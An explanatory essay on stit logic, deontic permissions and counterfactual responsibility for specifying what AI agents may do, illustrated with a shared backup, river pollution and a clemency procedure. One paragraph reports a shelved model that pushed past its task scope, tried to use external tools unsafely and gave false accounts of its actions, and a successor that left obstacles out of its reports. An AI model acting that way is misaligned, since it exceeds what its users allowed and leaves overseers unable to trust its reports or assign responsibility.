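# Causal responsibility and seeing-to-it in formal specifications of what an AI agent may do

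## What has to be specified, and a small example

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by editing files, running commands, sending messages or calling outside services. Whoever deploys an agent has to state what it may do, nearly always with a condition. For instance, it may delete old files as long as the customer backup survives, or restart a server provided that nobody loses work.

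Conditions like these become unclear when several parties act on the same system. If the backup disappears, the agent may have deleted it, another agent may have deleted it while the first stood by, or both may have sent the command at the same moment. Whether the first agent broke its condition depends on what "as long as" required of it, which ordinary language leaves open. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out several exact readings. They draw on deontic logic, which deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, and on the logic of agency, which deals with what it means for an agent to bring something about. The modern symbolic form of deontic logic goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951.

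### Permissions and accountability rules

A specification needs both permissions and accountability rules. A permission separates the actions an agent may take from those it may not. The agent, or a filter that screens its commands, has to apply it before acting, without knowing what everyone else is about to do. An accountability rule is applied afterwards, using a record of who did what, to identify the agents who are accountable for the result.

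Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, gives an example of a permission with two readings that set different limits. A city allows a large factory to discharge any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish survive. A smaller factory upstream can discharge up to 60 grams a day of the same pollutant, and the fish die if the two factories together exceed 100 grams. On the strict reading, the large factory may discharge only an amount that *ensures* the fish survive whatever the smaller factory does, so its limit is 40 grams. On the lenient reading, it may discharge any amount that *admits of* their survival, meaning that they can survive if the smaller factory limits its own discharge, so its limit is 100 grams.

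Suppose the large factory discharges 60 grams. Under the lenient reading, it has kept to its permission. But if the small factory also discharges 60 grams that day, the fish die, and the city still has to decide who answers for them. Under the strict reading, the large factory's 60 grams are a breach even on a day when the small factory discharges nothing and every fish lives. Whether the factory kept to its permission therefore doesn't determine whether fish die. The city needs both a permission that tells the factory in advance what it may discharge and an accountability rule for deciding who answers for any dead fish.

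The two rules also don't have to rest on the same test, and one reason is timing. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, adopt an existing distinction between anticipating responsibility, where an agent works out in advance whether a choice would make it responsible, and attributing responsibility after the choices are made. They treat actual causation as purely retrospective, so whether a deletion caused a loss can only be judged from a particular history, after someone has acted. A designer can still hold agents responsible for what they caused, but the matching permission has to range over possible futures or use some other test.

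There is also a gap between what people want and what an agent can follow. "The backup must survive" is a norm about the state of the storage system and mentions no agent, while "Agent A may not delete the backup" is a norm about what one agent does. In 1964, Roderick Chisholm proposed rewriting every norm that names an agent as a norm about states, so that "A may do this" becomes "it is permissible that A does this". According to Shi, the philosopher John Horty later showed that this does not always work. In practice, the difficulty in writing a specification is usually the reverse, since the operator knows which state to preserve and has to derive from it a rule for each agent's actions.

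In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had problems with "scope authorization": it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user and sometimes tried to use external tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also at times gave a false account of what it had or had not done. An agent that exceeds its scope violates the limits of its permission. False reporting damages accountability, since nobody can assign responsibility for an outcome without knowing which actions took place.

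Narrowing an agent's scope has drawbacks. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency of a model to give up on a task when it meets friction. The factory faces a similar trade-off, since the strict reading protects the fish but reduces the factory's allowance by 60 grams a day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model's results on most alignment tests resembled those of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Tests of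 this sort measure how often a model oversteps its limits, so they need an account of what those limits are, which a formal specification can supply.

### States, actions and profiles

The models in this literature differ in detail but share a simple core. A *state* is the situation at one moment, described as fully as the model requires. In each state, every agent picks one of the *actions* available to it. All agents act in the same step, and an *action profile* consists of one action for each agent. The profile leads to a next state, the *outcome*.

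To represent permissions, Shi adds a set of permitted actions in each state, which contains some or all of the actions available to the agent. This set must be non-empty, so that the agent always has something it may do. The requirement is easy to violate in practice. For example, an operator who forbids both changing a file and leaving it as it is has written a rule that no agent can obey, and Shi's model cannot represent that rule.

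Shi also requires every profile to have at least one next state. Naumov and Tao (2023) impose the same condition in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*. They explain that if a game could stop, it would be unclear whether an agent who stopped it had prevented a bad event or brought one about.

One profile may lead to any of several next states, chosen at random. Naumov and Tao list three ways to represent this. The profile can have several outcomes; a further agent, called Goddess, can determine the outcome by choosing at the same time as the players; or Goddess can have chosen secretly beforehand, so that the players are uncertain about the initial state. A game in any of these formats can be converted into the others. A specifier can therefore treat a disk that sometimes fails as one more agent with its own moves, so that "whatever the others do" also covers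 bad luck.

These pieces give the two verbs from the river example exact meanings. An action ensures a statement if the statement is true in every next state that can follow the action, whatever the other agents do and however chance turns out. An action admits of a statement if the statement is true in at least one of those next states, or equivalently, if the action does not ensure its negation. When there is a single agent and no chance, each action has exactly one result, so ensuring and admitting are the same, as Shi notes. The difficulties with conditional permissions arise only when there is a second agent or chance.

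A specification has to state how it treats inaction. Naumov and Tao count abstaining as an action, so an agent who does nothing has still made a choice and can be responsible for it. Karimian and colleagues also give their agents a move that amounts to waiting, but on their account of causation doing nothing is never an actual cause. A model without inaction would not show this disagreement, so the table in the example below includes inaction.

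### The backup example

A storage system holds a customer backup, and two agents have access to it. Agent A can delete the backup, leave it alone, or lock it against deletion. Agent B can delete it or leave it alone. They act at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice. The backup survives if A locks it or if both agents leave it alone. Otherwise, it is deleted.

Three actions for A and two for B make six profiles:

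| | B deletes | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A deletes** | gone | gone |
| **A leaves** | gone | survives |
| **A locks** | survives | survives |

A pair in brackets names a profile, with A's action first. In (leave, delete), A leaves the backup alone and B deletes it.

The table stipulates that the lock always blocks the deletion. In a real storage system, one request would reach the disk before the other, and a deletion that arrived just before the lock would succeed. The table also leaves out chance, so each profile has exactly one outcome. The backup exists before anyone acts, so the agents can keep it or lose it but cannot create it. Many conditions in real permissions likewise require the agent to preserve something that already exists.

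A has more control than B over whether the backup survives. A can ensure that it survives by locking it or ensure that it doesn't by deleting it, and the outcome depends on B only if A leaves the backup alone. B cannot ensure either result alone, because each of B's two actions is compatible with both. If A locks the backup, it survives even if B tries to delete it, and if A deletes it, it is lost even if B does nothing.

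The backup is lost in three profiles. In (delete, leave), A deletes it and B does nothing. In (leave, delete), B deletes it and A does nothing, although A could have locked it. In (delete, delete), both agents send the command, and either command would have deleted the backup on its own. The operator finds the same file missing in all three cases and needs a rule for deciding which agent is responsible.

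### Three tests and one ambiguous phrase

Formal work offers three main candidates for that rule. Under *seeing to it*, an agent is responsible for a result if its chosen action ensured the result and the result could have failed to occur. Under *prevention*, an agent is responsible for a result that occurred if the agent could have stopped it. Under *actual cause*, an agent is responsible for a result if what it did contributed to the result in the events that took place.

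The tests require different evidence. To test whether the agent saw to an outcome, an operator needs the action the agent took and the table of what could have followed. To test for prevention, the operator also needs the actions the agent could have taken but didn't. To test for actual cause, the operator relies mostly on the log to trace which moves brought about the outcome.

The phrase "causal responsibility" has two senses in the research papers. Karimian and colleagues use it only for responsibility that rests on an actual causal contribution. They warn in a footnote that other authors, among them Nicole Vincent and Giuseppe De Giacomo, use it for what Karimian and colleagues call strategic responsibility, which depends on the choices an agent had. Two of their examples show the difference. In the first, a prison guard loads a gun and a second guard shoots an inmate with it. Loading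 the gun is part of what caused the death. In the second, a doctor stays away and a patient dies. The doctor had a choice that mattered, but on their account the absence is not an actual cause of the death.

The two senses of "causal responsibility" are easy to confuse because the idea that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise underlies the prevention test and, as Naumov and Tao observe, also appears in definitions of causality. But Karimian and colleagues prove that an agent can be responsible in the strategic sense without being responsible in the causal sense, and vice versa, so a theorem about "causal responsibility" in one paper may be false under another paper's definition. It is safer to follow their usage, which keeps the phrase for actual causes and gives the prevention tests a different name.

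The test of actual cause comes from artificial intelligence research on causation. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causes with structural equations, which are rules stating how each variable depends on others, so that one can change a variable and work out what would have happened. Hana Chockler and Halpern built on this in 2004 to measure degrees of responsibility. Karimian and colleagues use a different formalism, designed for reasoning about sequences of actions. Earlier accounts of causation in that formalism assumed that agents act one at a time, but theirs lets agents act simultaneously, as A and B do.

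The idea of seeing to it comes from philosophical logic. Shi traces it to Brian Chellas in 1969 and to Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff in 1988, and the field is called STIT, for "seeing to it that". In 1995, Horty and Belnap described an agent as "deliberately" seeing to a result when its action guarantees the result and it had an alternative that would not have guaranteed it. Horty's 2001 book extended the theory to obligation. He ranks the possible outcomes, uses the ranking to identify the best actions, and derives from them what the agent ought to do. Shi specifies the permitted actions directly in the model, without a ranking, which is closer to how an engineer sets up an allow-list for an agent.

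## Test one: did the agent's choice guarantee the result?

Stit models represent time as a tree. Each point in the tree is a *moment*, and the branches above it are the different ways the world may go on. Branches never rejoin, so a moment has one past but several possible futures. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, and many histories can pass through the same moment. The tree model predates stit, and Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, credits it to Arthur Prior in 1967, with refinements by Richmond Thomason in 1970.

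A statement about the future can be true on one history through a moment and false on another, so logicians evaluate statements at a moment paired with a history. A statement is *settled* at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment. When A and B make their choices in the backup example, it is settled that the backup exists, but not that it will still exist one step later. The six profiles in the table correspond to six histories through that moment. Each would branch further as the agents kept acting, but six are enough for a single step.

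In these models, a choice is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has made it. When A locks the backup, two histories remain, one in which B tries to delete it and one in which B leaves it alone. A has three choices of two histories each, shown as the rows of the table, and B has two choices of three histories each, shown as the columns. Each agent's choices *partition* the histories, meaning that every history belongs to exactly one of them. It follows, as Bentzen (2009) points out in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, that no choice is empty and that every possible outcome is an outcome of some choice of every agent. An agent with nothing to decide still has one choice, which contains all the histories.

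Two further conditions restrict what counts as a choice.

The more important condition is *independence of agents*, which requires any combination of choices, one for each agent, to have at least one history in common. Informally, no agent can deprive another of a choice open to it at that moment (*Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, 2022). In the table, every row crosses every column, so A's lock makes B's deletion command fail but doesn't take away B's option of sending it. A designer who wants A to revoke B's access altogether needs a later moment at which B has fewer choices.

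Bentzen calls the independence condition rather strong, and suggests that readers who find a result of stit theory puzzling check whether independence causes it. Independence explains why B cannot guarantee the loss of the backup. If B had a choice that did so, some history would contain both that choice and A's lock, and on that history the backup would be both gone and safe. Independence also prevents an agent from forcing another agent's choice within a single step. Ramírez Abarca proves that if one agent sees to it that a second agent sees to something, then that something was already settled. According to *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007), Chellas's original operator from 1969 did not include independence, so results of this kind belong to the later theory.

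The other condition is called *no choice between undivided histories*. If two histories still share the next moment, no agent can choose between them now, as *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) explains. This matters for conditions with a long horizon. Suppose A locks the backup today and can unlock it tomorrow. The histories in which A unlocks it and those in which A doesn't all pass through the moment just after the lock, so they belong to the same choice today. Locking today therefore guarantees that the backup survives the next step, but not that it survives the month.

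### Results that were bound to happen

The simplest operator is now called the Chellas stit. The formula [A]φ means "A sees to it that φ". This formula is true at a moment *m* on a history *h* exactly when φ is true at *m* on every history in the choice that A makes on *h*. A's choice therefore guarantees φ, whatever the other agents or chance may still do.

On this definition, every agent sees to it that 1 + 1 = 2. The equation is true on every history, so it is true on every history consistent with the agent's choice, even if the agent chooses to do nothing. More generally, every agent sees to whatever is settled. Bentzen's example is the presence of air, which holds throughout most situations people would want to model but which nobody would count as something an agent does.

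This oddity is unacceptable in an accountability rule, though it may be harmless in a theory of agency. Suppose a disk failed last night and destroyed a file beyond recovery. This morning it is settled that the file is missing, so under the Chellas operator every agent in the model sees to it that the file is missing, including agents that never had access to the disk. Naumov and Tao find the operator problematic for this reason when "seeing to it" is treated as a form of responsibility.

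The *deliberative stit*, which Franz von Kutschera introduced in 1986 and John Horty, independently, in 1989, adds a second clause. Write it [A]ᵈφ. It is true at *m* on *h* when

- φ is true at *m* on every history in the choice that A makes on *h*, and
- φ is false at *m* on at least one history through *m*.

The second clause is the negative condition. The sum 1 + 1 = 2 fails it, and so does the file that was already missing. The name "deliberative" has misled people, since an agent can satisfy both clauses without intending anything. The word goes back to Aristotle's remark that one can deliberate only about what could be otherwise.

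The negative condition has two wordings in the literature: either the result could have failed, or the agent had another action that would not have guaranteed it. When the agent's choice guarantees the result, the two are equivalent. If φ is false on some history, that history cannot lie in the choice the agent made, so by the partition it lies in another of the agent's choices, which therefore does not guarantee φ. Neither wording requires that the agent could have *prevented* φ. If A could no longer lock the backup, it could only delete it or leave it alone. By deleting it, A would still see to the loss, because the backup might have survived if left alone. But A would have no action that kept the backup safe from B.

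Because of the negative condition, an agent can see to a statement without seeing to one of its logical consequences. Suppose A locks the backup, and the storage system writes a log entry at every step, whatever the agents do. The statement "the backup survives and there is a new log entry" is true on both histories in A's choice and would have been false if A had deleted the backup, so A sees to it. This statement logically implies "there is a new log entry", but that is true on all six histories, so it fails the negative condition and A doesn't see to it. Logicians say that the operator is not closed under logical consequence, whereas the Chellas stit is.

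An agent that guarantees φ also guarantees whatever φ implies, so the inference fails only where the consequence was already settled. Software can check the two clauses separately, using the Chellas operator for the guarantee and another test for whether the statement was settled. [A]ᵈφ is then short for "[A]φ, and φ is not settled". *Restricted Interpolation and Lack Thereof in Stit Logic* (2018) describes this as common practice, since the Chellas operator is somewhat simpler to work with.

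The opposite example is more worrying for people who write conditions, because A sees to a combined statement even though A couldn't control one half of it. If an incident report combines "the backup is gone" with "last night's disk failure destroyed the invoices", an agent that deleted the backup sees to the combined statement. Testing each condition separately is safer.

### When the result arrives

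Both operators evaluate φ at the moment of choice. In the backup example, the backup still exists at that moment on all six histories, so "the backup is gone" is false and A doesn't see to it, even by deleting. φ has to be "the backup will be gone at the next moment".

A later version called XSTIT builds the delay into the operator. It assumes time moves in steps, so each moment has exactly one successor along each history. "A sees to it that φ at the next step" is true at *m* on *h* when, for every history in the choice that A makes on *h*, φ is true at the successor of *m* along that history. This is the relation called *ensuring* in the river example. XSTIT in this form has no negative condition, so an accountability rule has to add that φ could have been false at the next step. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009) uses actions with this one-step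 delay to formalise the legal difference between committing an offence knowingly and recklessly.

The *achievement stit*, the operator that Belnap and Perloff favoured in the 1980s, works backward from a result that already holds to an earlier choice that secured it. A has achieved φ at the present moment if there was an earlier moment, the *witness*, that meets two requirements. First, φ is settled at every moment simultaneous with the present that A's choice at the witness left possible. Second, φ is not settled at some other simultaneous moment that was still possible before A chose. The definition needs a clock that runs across histories, such as a system's step count, to pick out what would have been the case at the same time had A chosen differently.

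Suppose an auditor finds on Friday that the backup is missing. If A scheduled an irreversible deletion on Monday, then under the achievement stit Monday is the witness and A achieved the loss, even though the file was untouched until later in the week. XSTIT applied on Monday shows nothing wrong with Tuesday's storage. When there is only one step, as in the earlier backup example, the achievement stit and XSTIT with the negative condition pick out the same choices. Later work mostly replaced the achievement stit with the Chellas and deliberative operators. In *In the realm of agents*, Belnap and Perloff say the deliberative version, so to speak, identifies the moment of the outcome with the moment of the choice.

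For the rest of the backup example, both the guarantee and the negative condition concern the next step.

### Refraining, means and effort

Permissions often require an agent to refrain from something, and stit handles this better than theories that treat actions as events. Belnap's reason was that sentences have negations, while actions and events do not. The stit operator turns one sentence into another, so one can negate the new sentence or put it inside a second stit.

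Defining refraining as not seeing to something is too broad. A person who isn't flying to the moon right now is not refraining from doing so, because the trip is impossible. Von Wright's stricter definition requires that the agent does not see to φ although one of its available choices would have done so. With the deliberative operator, this means that A refrains from seeing to φ if A sees to it that A does not see to φ. The outer operator's negative condition ensures that A could have seen to φ.

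When A leaves the backup alone, it refrains from seeing to the loss, since it could have deleted the file, and from seeing to the survival, since it could have locked the file. Locking the file also counts as refraining from seeing to the loss, so "refraining" covers both protecting the backup and ignoring it.

When B leaves the backup alone, it does not count as refraining from seeing to the loss, because none of its choices would have guaranteed the loss. Anyone who wants to credit B for this restraint has to describe it differently. Naumov and Tao allow basic statements to describe actions as well as outcomes, so a specification can contain the statement "B has sent a deletion command". B can see to that on its own, and can also refrain from it.

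The same device helps with another limitation, which is that the formulas specify an agent and a result but not what the agent did to produce it. Ramírez Abarca reports that the theory is nicknamed a "logic of actions without actions" for this reason. A may remove the backup with a delete command, overwrite it with zeros or reformat the whole disk, and "A sees to it that the backup is gone" describes all three cases. Belnap and Perloff designed the theory this way because they wanted to avoid treating actions as things in their own right and to refer to intention as little as possible.

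An operator who allows deletion but forbids reformatting needs a logic that can distinguish types of action. One extension, by Horty and Eric Pacuit, labels each choice by type, so that two choices at different moments can be identified as the same type. Dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs, goes further by naming the actions in its formulas, but its basic form has no names for agents.

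The test also ignores effort. A sees to the backup's survival if it locks the backup with one command, but not if it spends an hour persuading B not to delete it and B remains free to ignore the advice. Ignoring effort seems right for a permission, since the operator wants to know whether the backup is safe, but it looks harsh as a basis for praise or blame.

### The verdicts on the backup

Locking the backup ensures that it survives, and deleting it ensures that it is lost. Neither result was settled beforehand, so A sees to the backup's survival by locking it and to its loss by deleting it. If A leaves the backup alone, it sees to neither result. B never sees to either result because it can't ensure either on its own.

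| Profile | Result | Agent that sees to the result |
|---|---|---|
| (delete, delete) | gone | A |
| (delete, leave) | gone | A |
| (leave, delete) | gone | nobody |
| (leave, leave) | survives | nobody |
| (lock, delete) | survives | A |
| (lock, leave) | survives | A |

The test is useful in practice because A's entries depend only on A's choice. In general, an agent sees to φ either on every history in a given choice or on none of them, because the guarantee is a condition on the whole choice and the negative condition is a condition on the whole moment. A filter that screens A's commands can therefore apply the test before B moves, without predicting what B will do, and an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct afterwards the order in which the commands reached the disk. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (Van Berkel, 2023) lists legal reasoning and autonomous vehicles among the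 applications of stit, and a vehicle also has to judge its options before other drivers have made their choices.

Because the test doesn't depend on the course of events, it also doesn't test for causes. In (delete, delete), B's command may reach the disk first and leave nothing for A's to delete, but A still sees to the loss. Ramírez Abarca counts an agent who brings about a result in the stit sense as causally responsible for it. This is a third use of that phrase, and it doesn't identify whose command actually caused the result. Later theories add causal tests to stit to do that.

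The (leave, delete) row should trouble an operator. B sent the only deletion command and the backup is gone, yet neither agent saw to the loss. B is not responsible because A could have locked the backup, and A is not responsible because B could have left it alone. Under this test, an agent is not responsible for a result that another agent could still have changed.

The river example has a wide gap of the same kind. The large factory guarantees the death of the fish only if it discharges more than 100 grams by itself, and the small factory, with its lower limit, cannot guarantee it at all. If the large factory discharges more than 40 grams and up to 100, the fish may die without either factory having seen to their death. A city that held factories responsible only for deaths they saw to would often be unable to hold either one responsible.

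Chance widens the gap because it acts like another agent. Naumov and Tao adapt David Lewis's story of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, into a game where a throw might miss. The bottle shatters, but neither throw guaranteed that it would, so neither child saw to it. Real commands can fail too. If the model includes even a one-in-a-million chance that a deletion request times out, A's deletion no longer guarantees the loss, and A drops out of the table. The test gives sensible answers only if someone has first decided which failures are unlikely enough to leave out of the model.

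### The reply from group stit

Defenders of stit answer that in such cases the agents guarantee the result together. Horty added groups to the theory in his 2001 book. A group's choice on a history is the set of histories that its members' choices have in common, and the group sees to φ when φ is true on all of them. As with individuals, a responsibility rule also requires that φ could have been false. In the backup table, the joint choice of A and B is the single cell where A's row meets B's column. In the (leave, delete) cell, the backup is lost on every history but could have survived, so A and B together see to the loss although neither does so alone.

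Ramírez Abarca imagines a variation on *The Brothers Karamazov* in which old Fyodor fights back so hard that he is seriously harmed only if both Mitya and Smerdyakov attack him. If both do, neither has individually seen to his injury, but one could say that they hurt him collectively. The reply works well here because each man contributed a blow and each blow was necessary.

This test works less well for finding out who did what. Adding a member to a group can only narrow the set of histories left open, so a larger group guarantees everything that a smaller group inside it does. In (delete, leave), A sees to the loss by itself, so the group of A and B also sees to it, although B did nothing. If the group includes every agent and the model contains no chance, the group sees to everything that happens and could have gone otherwise. An accountability rule would therefore have to identify the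 smallest group that guarantees the result. In (delete, leave), the rule correctly identifies A alone, but it also identifies A alone in (delete, delete), so it would not hold B accountable even though B sent the same command.

Stit theorists also disagree about what a group can do. Most define a group's choices as exactly the overlaps of its members' choices. Others, including Broersen, allow the group's choices to be narrower than these overlaps, so agents acting together may guarantee something that their separate choices leave open. The second definition would suit agents that coordinate through a channel the model doesn't show. The definition a designer adopts also affects how hard it is for a computer to reason about groups.

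For (leave, delete), the smallest group is A and B together, so the verdict is the same for A, which left the backup unlocked, and B, which deleted it. An operator deciding whether to restrict B's access or require A to lock its files needs to know what each could have done differently.

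## Test two: could the agent have prevented the result?

When B deletes the backup and A leaves it unlocked, neither agent has seen to the loss, but either could have acted differently. The prevention test builds on that fact. It comes from the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that nobody is morally responsible for an act to which they had no alternative. Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 to attack it. Formal versions of the test check whether the agent could have made the result false, which depends on the model's assumptions about everyone else.

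### Whatever the others do, or given what they did

Naumov and Tao define an agent as *counterfactually responsible* for φ if φ is true and the agent had an action that would have made φ false whatever the other agents and chance did. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) defines a weaker notion, *weak passive responsibility*, which requires that φ is true and that the agent had an alternative that would have made φ false if the others had still behaved as they did.

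An action that prevents the result whatever the others do also prevents it given what they actually did, so counterfactual responsibility implies the weak passive kind, but not the other way round. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) draws the same comparison between Naumov and Tao's notion and its own, which keeps the others' actions fixed.

| Profile | Result | Counterfactually responsible | Weakly passively responsible |
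|---|---|---|---|
| (delete, delete) | gone | A | A |
| (delete, leave) | gone | A | A |
| (leave, delete) | gone | A | A and B |
| (leave, leave) | survives | A | A and B |
| (lock, delete) | survives | A | A |
| (lock, leave) | survives | A | A |

A is counterfactually responsible in every row, because it can always force the opposite result by locking or deleting. B can force neither result, so it is never counterfactually responsible. In (leave, delete), only A is therefore responsible, even though B ordered the deletion. Under the weak test, B is also responsible in that row, because it could have saved the file by doing nothing, given that A did nothing. B is not responsible under either version in (delete, delete), because A's command would have destroyed the file anyway.

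The strict version also depends on an agent's tools. With the lock, A can ensure that the backup survives, so A is counterfactually responsible even when B deletes it. If the operator takes away the lock, A can no longer ensure this, and nobody is counterfactually responsible for the loss in any profile. That includes (delete, leave), where only A deletes the backup, because B might have deleted it even if A had not.

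Naumov and Tao use an example of Joseph Halpern's to compare being able to prevent a result with seeing to it, or guaranteeing it. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, though each could have dumped nothing. The fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company could have prevented the deaths but neither guaranteed them. If it takes 80, A both guaranteed the deaths and could have prevented them, while B did neither. If it takes 50, each company guaranteed the deaths and neither could have prevented them.

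The terms "active" and "passive" come from Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, who wanted a logic for emotions, such as guilt and pride, that involve holding oneself or others responsible for what happened. An agent is actively responsible for a result if it makes the result happen, which corresponds to deliberative stit. It is passively responsible if it lets the result happen although it could have prevented it. "Passive" is a little misleading, since the agent doesn't have to be idle. When A deletes the backup, it is both actively and passively responsible for the loss.

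### Avoiding responsibility in advance

An agent can also apply the prevention test before it acts, by asking whether a plan might leave it passively responsible for a bad result. Parker and colleagues prove that agents that cannot communicate can coordinate this way. If every agent picks a plan that cannot leave it passively responsible for missing a shared goal, the agents reach the goal, provided it is reachable. In the backup example, A has to lock the file, because leaving it alone would make A responsible if B deleted it. B has to leave the file alone, because deleting it would make B responsible if A had left it alone.

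Often, however, no such plan exists. De Giacomo and colleagues describe an agent that must make sure a plant is watered exactly once, when it may or may not rain. If the agent doesn't water the plant and the day stays dry, it could have prevented the failure by watering. If the agent waters the plant and rain follows, it could have prevented the failure by holding back. The agent therefore couldn't follow an instruction never to risk weak passive responsibility.

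They therefore add a *strong* version, which an earlier paper, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), called "inexcusable". It requires an alternative that would have avoided the result and that is at least as good at avoiding it as the agent's own plan, however the environment behaves. An agent that decides not to water has an excuse if the day stays dry, since watering would have been the wrong choice on a day with one shower. An agent that waters the plant both day and night has no excuse, because that plan always fails, while never watering succeeds if it rains exactly once. An agent can always find a plan that carries no risk of strong passive responsibility, so a designer can reasonably demand one.

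### When one agent moves after another

So far the agents have moved at the same time. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2024) studies agents who take turns and can see every earlier move. An *extensive form game* represents this process as a tree in which one agent chooses at each branching point and each endpoint is an outcome.

Shi's main example is Montana's executive clemency procedure as of 2014, when a prisoner named Barry Beach applied. A board acted first. If it denied the petition, Beach stayed in prison and the matter ended. If it recommended clemency, the governor could grant or refuse it. There were therefore three possible outcomes. The last column of the table gives Shi's verdicts on seeing to it, which are explained below.

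| Moves | Beach | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board denies | in prison | nobody | Board |
| Board recommends, Governor refuses | in prison | Governor | Governor |
| Board recommends, Governor grants | free | Board and Governor | nobody |

In a game with turns, an agent is counterfactually responsible for φ if φ is true at the end and, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have made φ false whatever the others did from then on. Once the Board has recommended clemency, the Governor can free Beach on his own, so he is responsible if he refuses. The Board never has a strategy that frees Beach, because the Governor may refuse even if it recommends clemency. When Beach goes free, both are responsible, since either could have kept him in prison.

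Now suppose the Governor acts first and the Board has to approve his decision. Both still have to agree before Beach can leave prison, but a Governor who refuses is no longer counterfactually responsible for keeping him there, because the Board might have blocked a grant. The Board is now responsible if it turns down a grant. In either order, an agent who refuses is responsible under this test only if the other has already agreed.

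The same thing happens in the backup example. If A and B move at the same time and the profile is (leave, delete), B is not counterfactually responsible for the loss. If A moves first and B sees that A has left the file alone, B can make sure the file survives by leaving it alone too. If B deletes it instead, B is counterfactually responsible for the loss, and A remains responsible because it could have locked the file. An auditor therefore needs to know the order of the commands and whether the second agent could see the first one's move.

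The weak test depends less on who decides first. To apply it to agents who react to each other, one has to decide what it means to hold the others' behaviour fixed when some of that behaviour never took place. If the Board denies the petition, the record doesn't show how the Governor would have answered a recommendation. De Giacomo and colleagues require only that *some* strategy of the other side fits both the record and the specification of what that side can do. A strategy of granting clemency if the Board recommends it fits the record of a denial, so the Board is weakly responsible for keeping Beach in prison. Whichever of the two refuses is weakly responsible, regardless of who decides first.

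That can favor the accuser, since the Governor who fits the record may be quite unlike the real one. The assumption was sound in this case because, according to Shi, the Governor had expressed support for clemency and the Board had made clear it intended to deny the petition.

### Seeing to it over several moves

The Board's denial guaranteed that Beach would stay in prison, so a good account of seeing-to-it should cover this case. But when there are several moves, it is not obvious which choice must guarantee the result. Shi considers two existing answers and finds fault with both.

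*Strategic* seeing to it evaluates an agent's whole plan. The agent sees to φ if it has committed itself to a strategy that guarantees φ, and φ could have been false. Suppose the Governor plans to refuse any recommendation and the Board then denies the petition. The Governor's plan would have kept Beach in prison whatever the Board did, so he strategically sees to Beach's imprisonment even though he never made a decision. Nobody else can observe that plan, and punishing him for it would punish what Shi calls "thoughtcrime", whereas criminal law commonly requires a guilty act. If the agent is pre-programmed, an auditor can read its plan in its code, but the lack of a guilty act is still a problem, because an agent whose code contains an instruction to delete the backup next week has not yet deleted anything.

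The other answer is the achievement stit, which is based on the choice that removed the last possibility of the opposite result. When Beach goes free, that choice is the Governor's grant. But the Governor could not have guaranteed Beach's freedom at the outset, since the Board could have denied the petition. In a more troubling example from Shi, a doctor has a treatment that is certain to cure a patient in danger of death, but leaves the patient unattended for six days. The doctor gives the treatment on the seventh day, and the patient recovers. The treatment removed the last possibility of death, so the doctor achieved the cure, but few people would praise a doctor who had risked the patient's life for six days.

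Shi's own definition combines the decisive move with an ability that the agent never gives up. Let a *winning position* for an agent and a statement φ be a point in the tree from which the agent can force φ to be true at the end. The agent is responsible for seeing to φ in an outcome if

- every point on the path from the start to that outcome is a winning position for the agent and φ, and
- on that path, the agent made the move that removed the last possibility of φ being false.

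We find the winning positions by working backward from the endpoints. An endpoint is winning if φ is true there. A position where the agent moves is winning if at least one of the next positions is, and a position where someone else moves is winning only if all the next positions are.

The doctor fails the first condition. At the start, immediate treatment would guarantee a cure, but once the doctor leaves the patient unattended, the patient may die before the next chance to treat. The Governor who frees Beach also fails it, because he couldn't force that outcome at the start. When the Board denies the petition, the Governor could have forced Beach's imprisonment at every point by refusing to free him, but he made no decisive move. The Board meets both conditions.

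The first condition concerns what the agent could do, and doesn't require it to follow a plan that guarantees φ. An auditor can therefore apply the definition to the moves that took place, without asking what the agent had in mind. Shi proves that for any statement that is true in an outcome but not in all of them, exactly one agent makes the decisive move. Under the second condition, then, at most one agent can be responsible for seeing to any given result, so shared responsibility has to come from the prevention test or from groups.

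### Why a specification needs both tests

When all agents move once and at the same time, seeing to it is enough to define prevention. Write S for "A sees to it that", with the negative condition included. A is counterfactually responsible for φ exactly when

φ ∧ S ¬S ¬φ

is true: φ holds, and A sees to it that A does not see to the opposite. This is the stit account of refraining. A is counterfactually responsible for the loss of the backup when the backup is lost and A has refrained from seeing to its survival. Naumov and Tao prove that the reverse is impossible, so no formula built from counterfactual responsibility alone can express seeing to it.

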